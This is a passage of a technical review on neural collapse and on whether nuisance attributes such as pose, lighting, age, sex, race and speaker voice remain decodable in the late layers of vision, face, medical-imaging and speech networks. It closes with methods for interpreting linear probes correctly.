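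A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Two classes lie at $+1$ and $-1$ on the first axis, and the object's position shifts the features by $+a$ or $-a$ along a line at angle $\theta$ to that axis. Factorization is then $1-\cos^2\theta$, invariance is $1/(1+a^2)$, and the usual NC1 formula gives $\tfrac12a^2\cos^2\theta$.

| Shift $a$ | Angle $\theta$ | Invariance | Factorization | NC1 |
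|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 90° | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45° | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |

NC1 falls both when the shift shrinks and when it points less along the class axis, so a low value could mean that the network is either invariant or factorized.

Neither measure is a probe score, and without noise a linear probe could decode position perfectly in all four rows. The angle affects decoding when features are noisy and labelled examples are few, as Lindsey and Issa found in a simulation with ten binary attributes. Linear classifiers trained on a few examples got worse at telling two attributes apart as the attributes' directions came closer together.

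### Four scene parameters in many networks

To compare networks, Lindsey and Issa started from 100 base scenes and made ten variations of each for each of four parameters, 4,000 images in all:

- **Background:** ten different photographs behind the same object.
- **Lighting:** random changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the image.
- **Object pose:** rotations of up to 90 degrees either way about three axes, together with shifts in position and changes in size.
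- **Viewpoint:** crops that covered between 20% and 100% of the image.

"Pose" here includes the position and size that Hong and colleagues decoded separately. "Lighting" means adjustments to the finished image, not changes to the light sources in the scene.

The networks included ordinary classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet, contrastive networks, and networks trained on tasks such as colourizing images. Most used the ResNet-50 architecture, and the baseline was a ResNet-50 with random weights. At the penultimate layer, trained networks had higher factorization than the baseline for all four parameters, but invariance typically rose for background and lighting and fell for pose and viewpoint.

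After contrastive training, viewpoint took up a larger share of the variance than it did with random weights. This is striking because the crops and colour changes follow the standard recipe for such training, which rewards a network for giving two crops of the same image similar features.

A factor's share of the variance can grow even if its effect doesn't, though. Suppose background contributes 40 units of variance in an untrained network, and lighting, pose and viewpoint contribute 20 each. If training halves the contributions of background and lighting and leaves the other two unchanged, the total drops from 100 to 70. Pose now accounts for 29% of the variance instead of 20%, so its invariance falls from 0.80 to 0.71, although the features respond to pose as they did before.

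Factorization can also be high simply because a layer has many units. The averages over 100 base scenes span at most 99 directions, while the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. A direction chosen at random would have, on average, less than 5% of its variance in those 99 directions, which gives a factorization above 0.95. The relevant measure is therefore the increase over the untrained network, which was consistent.

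Lindsey and Issa applied the same measures to monkey recordings in which object identity varied independently of pose and background. Both factorization and invariance rose from V4 to IT. To test whether factorization matters for recognition, they rotated the mean responses to the objects so that the main directions of variation between objects coincided with the main directions of variation within them. This leaves the total variance within and between objects unchanged, and so also the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, but probes became much worse at identifying which of the 64 objects was present. IT evidently relies on keeping variation from pose and background in different directions from the variation between objects, as well as on making it smaller.

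Networks with higher factorization tended to better predict brain activity and behaviour across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. Invariance to background and lighting was also associated with better predictions, but invariance to pose and viewpoint was not. Lindsey and Issa describe this evidence as mainly correlational. It suggests that a network can resemble the visual system without discarding pose, but it does not show that factorization causes the resemblance.

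### Attributes that weaken with depth

In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues found much clearer losses in VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. They showed it 1,500 validation images and sampled 250 units from each layer. For each unit, they estimated the mutual information between its activation and a property of the part of the image it responds to, after sorting both into 20 bins.

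Information about average brightness fell steadily with depth, and training removed a large part of it in the first layer. Random filters often have weights of mostly one sign and so respond to overall brightness, whereas trained filters tend to have positive and negative weights that cancel. Information about contrast rose until the third convolutional layer and then dropped below its level in an untrained network. Information about the dominant edge orientation peaked in the fifth layer and then also dropped below its untrained level. Information about corners, measured as pairs of orientations, peaked in the fifth layer too but declined more gradually.

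To separate the effects of training from those of architecture, Muratore and colleagues also kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and gave all later layers random weights. Contrast information kept rising through the random convolutional layers, so its decline in the trained network is not just a result of depth. Much of the decline in orientation information occurred even with random weights, but the last layers of the trained network held less of it than the random ones did.

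These measurements are all of single units, but a probe combines many. Suppose each of 250 units has a correlation of only 0.1 with contrast, and the rest of its variation is independent Gaussian noise. One unit then carries only 0.005 nats about contrast. The average of all 250 has a correlation of 0.85 with contrast, and together they carry 0.63 nats. Training could therefore spread an attribute over many units, and this would appear as a loss in the single-unit measure. Noise in real units isn't independent, so the gain from combining them would usually be smaller.

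The property itself also changes with depth. Early units respond to a few pixels and late units to the whole image, so "contrast" means the sharpness of a tiny patch for an early unit and an average over the whole image for a late one.

Object shape shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used two sets of images in which shape did not predict category. One had 32 images of animals and other things, half elongated and half compact. The other had 54 images from six categories and nine types of shape. For each layer of four ImageNet networks, they calculated how much the features differed between every pair of images, then correlated these differences with people's ratings of how much the objects differed in shape or in category.

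The correlation with category stayed near or below the threshold of significance through most of the layers and peaked at the last one. The correlation with shape was already present in most first layers, grew or fluctuated through the middle ones, and dropped towards the end. At the last layer it was still between 0.29 and 0.60 for the first set of images and between 0.28 and 0.36 for the second, about as high as the correlation with category. In brain scans of people viewing the same images, the correlation with shape also fell and the correlation with category rose from V1 to the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, which is roughly the human counterpart of IT.

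A correlation like this can fall just because another attribute has grown. If shape alone determines the differences between images, their correlation with shape is 1. Adding an independent category component with twice the weight lowers it to $1/\sqrt{1+2^2}=0.45$, although the part due to shape hasn't changed and a probe for shape could remain just as accurate.

*Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* compared the strength of object identity with that of four other features in human visual cortex. Identity became stronger along the visual pathway, while the other features became weaker. At the higher stages, identity was stronger than image statistics and spatial frequency, but not stronger than position or size. This resembles the result in Lindsey and Issa's networks, where invariance to aspects of appearance rose and invariance to spatial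 changes fell.

The same group reports that, in human cortex, the relations among objects (which ones resemble which) become more stable under changes such as a shift in position. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* reports that these relations become less stable in the higher layers of 14 convolutional networks. One explanation is that position still affects late features, since the relations would not change at all if those features were invariant to position. Collapse could also produce this result, because once classes are nearly equally far apart, their similarities differ so little that small fluctuations can reorder them.

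### Reconciling the results

| Study | Attribute | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Position, size, rotation | Linear probes | Earlier layers; earlier in training for position | More decodable |
| Slatton and colleagues | Position, size | Neurons needed by a linear readout | Pixels, V4 and IT | Fewer needed in IT |
| Lindsey and Issa | Pose, viewpoint | Share of variance | Untrained network | Larger share |
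| Lindsey and Issa | Background, lighting | Share of variance | Untrained network | Smaller share |
| Muratore and colleagues | Brightness, contrast, orientation | Information in single units | Earlier layers and untrained network | Less information |
| Zeman and colleagues | Shape | Similarity between images | Earlier layers | Weaker at the end, still present |

Whether an attribute becomes easier or harder to decode in later layers depends largely on the kind of attribute. Brightness is a weighted sum of pixels, so a linear probe decodes it as well as possible from the raw image, and later layers can only match that or do worse. A linear probe on the raw image can barely decode the position of an object in clutter, so later layers can do better. The suppression that Hermann and Lampinen found in synthetic images fits this pattern for colour, which was perfectly decodable before training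 and could only decline. It fits less well for texture, which had room to improve but still declined when it was not the target.

Position is easier to decode from later layers than from earlier ones or from the pixels, but a gain over the pixels does not by itself show that training helped, since random layers can also make an attribute easier to decode. The rise during training is better evidence, but it comes from a single small network. Lindsey and Issa compared many networks with randomly weighted ones, but they measured variance, not decoding. No study in the table used probes to decode position, lighting and contrast in the same set of trained and untrained networks.

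None of the studies established how far its networks had collapsed. Ordinary networks often collapse only partly, and the test images in the 2016 experiment were very different from the training data. According to Yamins, the group trained its network on photographs that included none of the eight test categories. Even if every training class had contracted to a point, the features of a rendered chair in front of an unrelated landscape could still vary with the chair's position. The finding shows that learning to categorize need not remove position, but not what happens to position in a strongly collapsed layer.

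The measurements over training leave the same gap. Position decoding improved while the network was still getting better at categorizing, but neural collapse occurs mostly after the training error has reached zero. In the contrastive networks that Xue and colleagues trained, subclasses became more decodable for about 200 epochs and then less so. Position could follow the same course, and measurements that stop when categorization stops improving would miss the decline.

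## Age, sex, pose and speaker in face, medical and speech networks

The late layers of face recognition networks retain a person's sex and age better than the pose of the head. Patients' sex and race can be predicted well above chance from the late layers of disease classifiers, while speech recognizers lose most of the information about the speaker's voice. A stored feature vector can therefore reveal more about people than they agreed to share, and a diagnosis can come to depend on race or sex. Only one of the main studies, a 2024 study of medical images, measured neural collapse. The others only probed for these attributes, so they show what late layers retain but not whether collapse is the reason.

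### Expressivity of age, sex and yaw

In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet, both trained only to identify people. They estimated how much the networks' features revealed about age, sex and yaw (how far the head is turned left or right). Their test images were stills and video frames of 3,531 people.

Their measure, expressivity, is an estimate of mutual information that comes from a second, small network. This network takes a feature vector $f$ and an attribute value $a$ and outputs one number, $T(f,a)$. Its training maximises

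$$\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}T(f_i,a_i)-\log\left(\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}e^{T(f_i,\tilde a_i)}\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the true value for image $i$ in a batch of $b$ images, and $\tilde a_i$ is a value drawn at random from the data. If the features reveal nothing about the attribute, true pairs look just like random pairs, and the best possible value is zero. Now suppose half the faces are male and the features reveal sex perfectly. The small network can output $c$ for every matching pair and a very low number for every mismatch. Half the random pairs match by luck, so the expression comes to $c-\log(\tfrac12e^c)=\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. Dhar and colleagues trained the small network from 16 random starts and averaged the results.

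In the final layer of both networks, age had the highest expressivity, followed by sex and then yaw. This order is hard to interpret because the attributes have different maximum scores. An attribute with two equally common values can reach 0.69 nats, while one with 40 can reach 3.7. Dhar and colleagues give this as one reason for age's high score. Their other reasons are that most photographs of a person came from a short period, so age correlated with identity, and that the age values were estimated automatically from the face's appearance.

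For yaw, they also fitted linear regressions to the features of the ResNet-101:

| Layer | Expressivity of yaw | Regression error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer, seventh block | 1.36 | 11.42° |
| Convolutional layer, ninth block | 1.48 | 8.64° |
| Final pooling layer | 1.23 | 11.57° |
| Final fully connected layer | 0.59 | 11.65° |

Between the last two layers, expressivity halves but the regression error hardly changes, possibly because the layers have different numbers of features. The regressions used 3,000 training images. With that many images, a plain least-squares fit on the pooling layer's 2,048 features has about 1.8 times the error it would have with unlimited data. For the final layer's 512 features, the factor is about 1.1. The pooling layer therefore probably encodes yaw more accurately than the table suggests, and the final layer probably loses some of that information.

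Comparing one layer at different times avoids this problem. The expressivity of all three attributes in the final layer peaked early, within 25,000 training steps for the ResNet-101, and then declined. Yaw fell fastest, from 1.13 at step 25,000 to 0.59 at step 200,000, and its regression error rose from 9.40° to 11.65°. Age changed little, with an error of 8.06 years at step 50,000, 7.70 at step 100,000 and 8.11 at step 200,000. The expressivity of identity generally kept rising over the same period, so the networks were losing information about yaw while still getting better at telling people apart. This may have been well before the terminal phase of training.

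### Lighting and viewpoint within each identity

A network's features can still encode pose when the score for yaw is low. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, used fully controlled images to test a similar ResNet-101, trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They rendered laser scans of 70 male and 70 female heads from five viewpoints, between frontal and 60° to the side, once under ambient light and once under a spotlight, for a total of 1,400 images.

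A t-SNE map of the 512 final features had a male and a female region, and within each region every person had a separate cluster. Inside each person's cluster, the images were grouped by lighting, and within each lighting group they were ordered by viewpoint. Linear probes on the full features classified sex with 98.2% accuracy and lighting with 95.2%, where chance is 50% for both. They predicted viewpoint with an average error of 6.3°, compared with 17° for always guessing 30°.

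The map exaggerates the effects of lighting and viewpoint because t-SNE enlarges tight groups. When Hill and colleagues compared the features directly, identity affected similarity far more than viewing conditions did. They then morphed the heads towards an average face. When only a quarter or half of a person's distinctive shape remained, many images grouped by viewpoint and lighting instead of by person. The variation from viewing conditions was therefore small compared with the differences between people, but still orderly, much like the faint variation in the theory of partial collapse.

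### Why sex and age survive better than pose

A face recognizer treats each person as a class. Sex is the same in every photograph of a person, so even fully collapsed features could preserve it, as they could any attribute determined by the class. Age is nearly constant if the photographs were taken within a short period, but pose changes from one photograph to the next.

With fully collapsed features, the best possible guess for any attribute is the person's average. If age has a standard deviation of 12 years between people and 2 years between photographs of the same person, that average accounts for $144/(144+4)=97\%$ of the variance in age. If yaw has a standard deviation of 5° between people's averages and 25° between photographs of the same person, the average accounts for only $25/(25+625)=4\%$. Training that pulls a person's photographs together would therefore preserve nearly all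 of the variation in age and remove nearly all of the variation in yaw.

Some real attributes are hard to classify as either fixed or changeable. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, trained six ResNet-50 face recognizers and used their hidden layers to predict 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. For each layer and attribute, they reduced the features to eight components chosen for that attribute and fitted a simple classifier with curved decision boundaries. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same networks directly on the 40 attributes.

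| Attribute | Best layer of the face recognizers | Networks fine-tuned on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Hat | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Smiling | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Blurry photograph | 83.4% | 95.2% |
| Narrow eyes | 71.3% | 85.6% |
| Necklace | 62.7% | 86.2% |
| Average of all 40 | 83.1% | 90.2% |

The face recognizers came within three percentage points for some attributes, but the average gap was seven. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because Diniz and Schwartz fitted their classifiers on balanced samples, whereas a network fine-tuned on the natural proportions can score well on a rare attribute by seldom predicting it.

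These figures are also for the best layer for each attribute, which may not be a late one. For most attributes, accuracy levelled off early or rose slowly with depth, but it fell with depth for attributes that vary between photographs of the same person, such as blur, pale skin (which partly reflects bright lighting) and the position of the mouth. Eyeglasses and hats didn't follow this pattern. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that people tend to wear the same accessories in many of their photographs, which would make accessories useful for recognizing them.

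Measurements on final features show the same exceptions. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a nonlinear classifier to predict 113 attributes from the output of two widely used face recognizers, FaceNet and ArcFace. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faces with and without the attribute. It exceeded 90% for 39 attributes, and for another 35 on the half of the faces where the classifier was most confident. With FaceNet, balanced accuracy was 98.9% for sex, 97.3% for eyeglasses and 95.4% for hats, but only 85.5% for "young", 74.5% for a slightly open mouth and 74.3% for blur.

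The test faces belonged to people not in the classifier's training data. A grouping learned on a perfect simplex does not extend to new classes, so the 98.9% for sex means that the features of different people are arranged by sex.

Some of the changeable attributes may be decodable only because they correlate with sex. In the celebrity photographs, nearly everyone wearing lipstick was a woman. If half the faces are women, and 80% of the women but none of the men wear lipstick, a classifier that labels every woman as wearing lipstick is right about all the wearers and five-sixths of the non-wearers. Its balanced accuracy is 92%, close to the measured 92.8%. Sex can't explain the result for eyeglasses so easily.

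Terhörst and colleagues see a privacy problem here, because many people who give a system their face data consent only to recognition. Restricting the training labels doesn't solve it. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, report that a network trained only to classify faces as male or female also learned to recognize identities and races, including races missing from its training data. Full collapse would have removed the identity information, because each person is a subclass of one of the two trained classes.

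### Race and sex in disease classifiers

Chest X-rays reveal sex, age and race to a neural network, although radiologists can't normally see race in them. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, asked what a disease classifier retains of this information. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect 14 conditions, froze it, and fitted a linear probe for self-reported race to the penultimate layer. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Chance is 0.5. The results for CheXpert, one of two large X-ray collections they used, were:

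| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was no more decodable after training on X-rays than after training on everyday photographs. A successful probe is therefore not evidence that the disease classifier learned to detect race, let alone that it uses race in its diagnoses. Race was still more decodable than in a network with random weights, unlike the nuisance attributes in Hermann and Lampinen's synthetic images. But the disease classifier's features lacked much of the available information. A network trained on disease, race and sex together had an average AUC about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex than the probes on the disease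 classifier.

How much a network can retain about a patient's attributes depends on how much the images reveal. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured this by training networks to predict patient groups directly from the images. They used five datasets: two of chest X-rays (CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR), two of skin photographs (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k) and one of the back of the eye (PAPILA). Across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute (sex, age, race or skin type), the AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in the eye images to 0.986 for sex in the MIMIC-CXR X-rays.

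They then simulated underdiagnosis by labelling a random quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Whether this harms that group depends on whether the network can identify its members. For example, an image might indicate disease with a probability of 60%. If the network can identify the patient as a member of the mislabelled group, the probability of a "sick" label is only $0.75\times60\%=45\%$, so it should predict "healthy". If it can't and the groups are equally common, the probability averages 52.5% across the two groups, so it should predict disease.

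The experiments supported this reasoning. Accuracy didn't fall significantly in any combination with a group AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to separate.

Linear probes showed a matching change in the features. After training on the mislabelled data, the features encoded more about the group when the images revealed more about it. Mislabelling had made the group useful for predicting the label, so it was no longer purely a nuisance attribute. Jones and colleagues found no significant association of this kind after training on the original labels. Those features could still have contained group information, since Glocker and colleagues had decoded sex with an AUC above 0.90 from disease classifiers trained without any added mislabelling.

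### Collapse and patient groups

In *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification*, Mouheb, Elbatel and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment and also measured NC1 to NC4. They grouped patients by sex and by age in PAPILA and HAM10000, and by sex and by race in CheXpert. The networks classified each image as healthy or not. Again, a quarter of the sick patients in one group (women, patients aged 60 or over, or non-White patients) were wrongly labelled healthy. They compared networks from early in training with networks trained for 200 epochs, using ten random starts for each combination.

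After 200 epochs, NC1 on the training images was close to zero. Early in training, probes on the features recovered nearly as much group information as networks trained directly on the images. By the end, the probes recovered clearly less about race in CheXpert, but they still recovered sex in the same X-rays with a high AUC.

This is the most direct evidence from realistic data that a nuisance attribute can fade as a network collapses, but it is mixed. Although NC1 was near zero on the training images, sex could remain in the features of new images, or in directions perpendicular to the single line that the usual formula measures for two classes. The networks compared also differ in length of training, so memorization of the wrong labels could have altered the features in other ways. The early networks are probably closer to those in ordinary use, since Hill, LaBonte and colleagues saw no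 strong evidence of collapse during standard fine-tuning on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Losing group information did not make the diagnoses fairer. Mouheb and colleagues describe training in two stages. The network first learns from the correct labels, and mislabelled patients lie near the other sick patients in feature space. To collapse fully, it must then move them to the "healthy" cluster, so similar images end up with opposite features. After 200 epochs, networks trained on the wrong labels had a lower F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) than networks trained on the correct ones. The mislabelled group did worse in all six combinations, and the other group in four.

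### Encoding, fairness and privacy

An attribute that a probe can decode need not affect the diagnosis, because the final layer may ignore it. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) concludes that removing demographic information from features is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Age, for example, may help a network interpret an X-ray correctly. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that the penultimate layers of disease classifiers encode age, race and sex for several types of image. Error rates differed by up to 30% between age groups, but the paper also distinguishes encoding an attribute from using it.

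*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026) tested whether disease classifiers use the demographic information in chest X-ray features. Askari and Golnari extracted the features with large pretrained image encoders, erased the linearly decodable part of sex, race and age, and then trained small disease classifiers on what was left. The experiment does not test whether training removes demographic information, because the encoders are not collapsed disease classifiers.

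Before erasure, patients under 40 were wrongly called healthy more often than the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points with one encoder and 13.6 with another. Erasure reduced these gaps to 5.4 and 10.1 points. It did not make it harder for an attacker to work out whether a patient's X-rays were in the training set, which is a different privacy risk. The AUC of such attacks went from 0.698 to 0.700 with the first encoder and from 0.907 to 0.913 with the second. The erasure was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still identify sex from the second encoder's features with an AUC of 0.994.

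### The speaker's voice in a speech recognizer

A speech recognizer has to produce the same words whoever says them, so the speaker's voice is a nuisance attribute, as pose is in face recognition. In *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) trained recognizers on 100 hours of read English, froze them, and trained a separate network for each layer to reconstruct the original sound from that layer's activations. They could then listen to the reconstructions to hear what happened to the voice at each layer.

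To measure how much of the voice remained, pairs of reconstructed recordings were given to a speaker verification system, which judges whether two recordings have the same speaker. Its equal error rate is the error at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. This rate was 3.3% on the original recordings, and chance is 50%. In a recognizer with four convolutional and five recurrent layers, it was 4.4% at the first convolutional layer, 7.2% at the fourth, 16.5% at the first recurrent layer, 30.0% at the third and 48.1% at the fifth. Human listeners heard two speakers and had to pick which of them spoke in a third recording. They also made far more mistakes with the deeper layers.

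Background noise also faded in a recognizer trained on noisy speech. When Li and colleagues gave it speech mixed with piano music, the music was mostly gone from the reconstruction at the first recurrent layer. The music was still there when they used a recognizer trained only on clean speech.

The 48.1% is weaker evidence of a lost attribute than the same result from a linear probe would be. The reconstruction networks were trained to match the overall sound, one short frame at a time, which did little to reward amplifying faint traces of the voice. The verification system had learned from real recordings, so poor sound quality alone could have raised its error. Li and colleagues didn't measure collapse, and it is unlikely to have gone far, because their recognizers got between 22% and 31% of the words wrong on new speech and each frame's sound depends on the sounds around it as well as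 on the word.

### Speaker and sex in an audio language model

*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar decline in a very different system. The study used linear probes on Gemma-4-12B, a Google language model that takes in raw sound without a separate speech network. The model predicts the next token and doesn't classify speakers or words, so the usual account of neural collapse doesn't apply directly, and the study didn't measure collapse.

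Rahul and colleagues ran 4,620 recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences, through the model and averaged the activations over each recording. At layer 6, a probe identified which of the 462 speakers was talking with 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 1.6% by layer 24 and 0.4% by layer 48, the last. The speaker's sex could be decoded with a score of 0.998 out of 1 at layer 8, and they report the same score for the last layer. However, their table shows that the score dropped below 95% of its peak somewhere after layer 33, so it must have dipped and recovered if both figures are right.

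The two results are consistent. Guessing at random among speakers of the correct sex would identify the right person in $2/462=0.43\%$ of cases, which is about the last layer's accuracy. Identifying one speaker among hundreds requires many fine distinctions, each learned from about eight recordings per person, while identifying sex requires only one distinction.

Selective loss of nuisance attributes can't explain the whole pattern. The probes' score for individual speech sounds, which carry the words, also fell, from 0.65 at layer 11 to 0.08 at the last layer. Voice pitch remained partly decodable, with 24% of its variance explained at the last layer, down from 93% at layer 4.

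## How to tell a removed attribute from a faint one

When a probe for position fails on a collapsed layer, the network may have removed position or only shrunk it, and the score alone doesn't show which. A successful probe is ambiguous too, because its score can come from the class, from the architecture or from the probe's own ability to memorise. Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- **Existence:** do the feature vectors depend on the attribute at all?
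- **Accessibility:** can a linear probe recover the attribute with a realistic amount of data and noise?
- **Use:** does the network's output depend on the attribute through these features?

Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information being present and being accessible with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the bytes that encode it. The printout contains all the information in the photograph, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it.

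The checks below deal with existence and accessibility before use, and each rules out a particular mistake.

### Collapse and class membership

The first check is to measure NC1 with the same inputs, layer and pooling as the probe. Otherwise, researchers may attribute a result to collapse when the features of those inputs never contracted. They also need the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, because NC1 leaves out variation orthogonal to the class means.

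The next check removes the information about the attribute that can be predicted from the class. Researchers can fit a separate probe within each class, or subtract each class's mean from its features and fit one probe to all classes. They should compute the means from the probe's training images only and apply them unchanged to the test images. Otherwise, the test images will influence their own correction. The brain-imaging study *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* follows this rule when it removes confounding variables.

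A single probe for all classes can also miss an attribute. If moving the animal to the right in the image shifts dog features in one direction and cat features in the opposite direction, the two effects cancel, whereas a separate probe for each class would detect both.

*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a more general method. One probe receives the class label and a vector of zeros, and another receives the label and the features. The difference between their scores measures how much information about the attribute the features add to the class label.

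*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides this gain by the largest gain possible. The scores are $R^2$ values, meaning the share of an attribute's variance that a probe predicts on new inputs (not the class-separation measure of Kornblith and colleagues). Suppose species alone predicts brightness with an $R^2$ of 0.2, species and features together reach 0.55, and the full image allows 0.9. The features then provide $(0.55-0.2)/(0.9-0.2)=50\%$ of the gain that the full image allows over species alone.

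### Feature scale and the probe's penalty

A ridge probe is a linear regression that adds $\lambda$ times the sum of its squared weights to its squared error. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) derive the weight that it gives to one principal component $v$ of the features:

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_v}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}_v$ is the covariance between the attribute and the features along $v$, $\sigma_v^2$ is the features' variance along $v$, and $n$ is the number of training inputs. The penalty therefore multiplies the predictions from that direction by

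$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n}.$$

If the attribute lies along $v$ alone, the penalty reduces its $R^2$ to $1-(1-\kappa)^2$ times the unpenalized value. When $\lambda/n$ equals $\sigma_v^2$, this factor is 75%. If collapse then shrinks the features tenfold, $\sigma_v^2$ falls a hundredfold and the factor drops to 2%, although the features contain the same information as before.

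To avoid this, researchers can subtract the class means, then rescale the remaining variation to an average variance of 1, and choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation over a wide range. Subtracting the class means first matters because differences between classes account for most of the variance of most activations in a collapsed layer, so rescaling each activation before the subtraction barely enlarges the faint variation.

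But dropping the penalty altogether can give large weights to directions unrelated to the attribute. Such a direction still has a small covariance with the attribute in any finite sample, and Emneby and colleagues show that, without a penalty, the resulting weight grows as the direction's variance shrinks. They fitted probes for people's birth years to the features of Llama-2-7B, a language model, using 8,000 names and 4,096 activations. The unpenalised probe had a squared error of 0.05 on its training names and 0.38 on the fifth of the names they held out. A ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28.

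### Untrained networks

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show how much the penalty can distort a comparison with an untrained network. They rendered 10,000 scenes in each of two drawing styles, with four people and two animals in every scene, and used ridge probes to predict the figures' 12 position coordinates. The main network was DINOv3, an image transformer that Meta trained without class labels.

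With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the average $R^2$ was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. The features of untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the same penalty hurt them much more. With cross-validated penalties, the untrained copy reached 0.66 and the pretrained network 0.91. Kutluozen and colleagues also tested networks trained on class labels, including DeiT, another transformer:

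| Network | Training labels | $R^2$, pretrained | $R^2$, untrained | Variance explained by position, pretrained | Variance explained by position, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | None | 0.91 | 0.66 | 19% | 2% |
| DeiT | Classes | 0.89 | 0.55 | 19% | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | Classes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 33% | 22% |

(Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts, because its untrained copy used uncalibrated normalization statistics.)

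The architecture provides much of DINOv3's $R^2$ of 0.91 without any training, so that score doesn't prove that the model learned to represent position. Nor does an $R^2$ of 0.33 prove that the untrained features lack most of the information about position, because half of the shortfall came from the probe's penalty. A collapsed layer also has low variance within classes, so a fixed penalty can make a faint attribute look as if it had been removed.

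Whether a probe's score counts as a gain or a loss can depend on the baseline. A linear probe on the raw pixels, reduced to 32 by 32, reached 0.995, probably because each figure stayed within its own part of a simple scene. DINOv3's 0.91 is therefore a gain over its untrained copy but a loss compared with the image.

An attribute's share of the variance is a poor guide to whether it can be decoded, as in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues. In untrained DINOv3, position accounted for 2% of the variance, yet a tuned probe predicted two-thirds of the variation in position. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in wav2vec2, a speech network, after fine-tuning for speech recognition. A linear probe on the top layers identified speakers better than chance, although speaker identity contributed very little to a regression that reconstructed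 the features.

Comparisons between layers also need a separately tuned penalty for each layer. Otherwise an attribute may seem to disappear with depth only because the features get smaller.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A powerful probe can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model that produces a feature vector for each word in a sentence. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

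| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its slightly higher accuracy is poor evidence that the features contain extra information. Memorisation can also make comparisons between layers misleading. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes use it as a shortcut.

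For the animal classifier, a similar control would give each animal a random label and keep it across all its photographs. If a probe can predict these labels on new photographs of the same animals, it can memorise individuals, so a test for breed should use animals that don't appear in the probe's training set.

A simpler control shuffles the attribute's true labels within each class. This keeps the link between class and attribute but breaks the link between the attribute and the individual photograph. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar shuffle for language-model states, mixing labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. If a probe for lighting scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, it was predicting lighting from the class.

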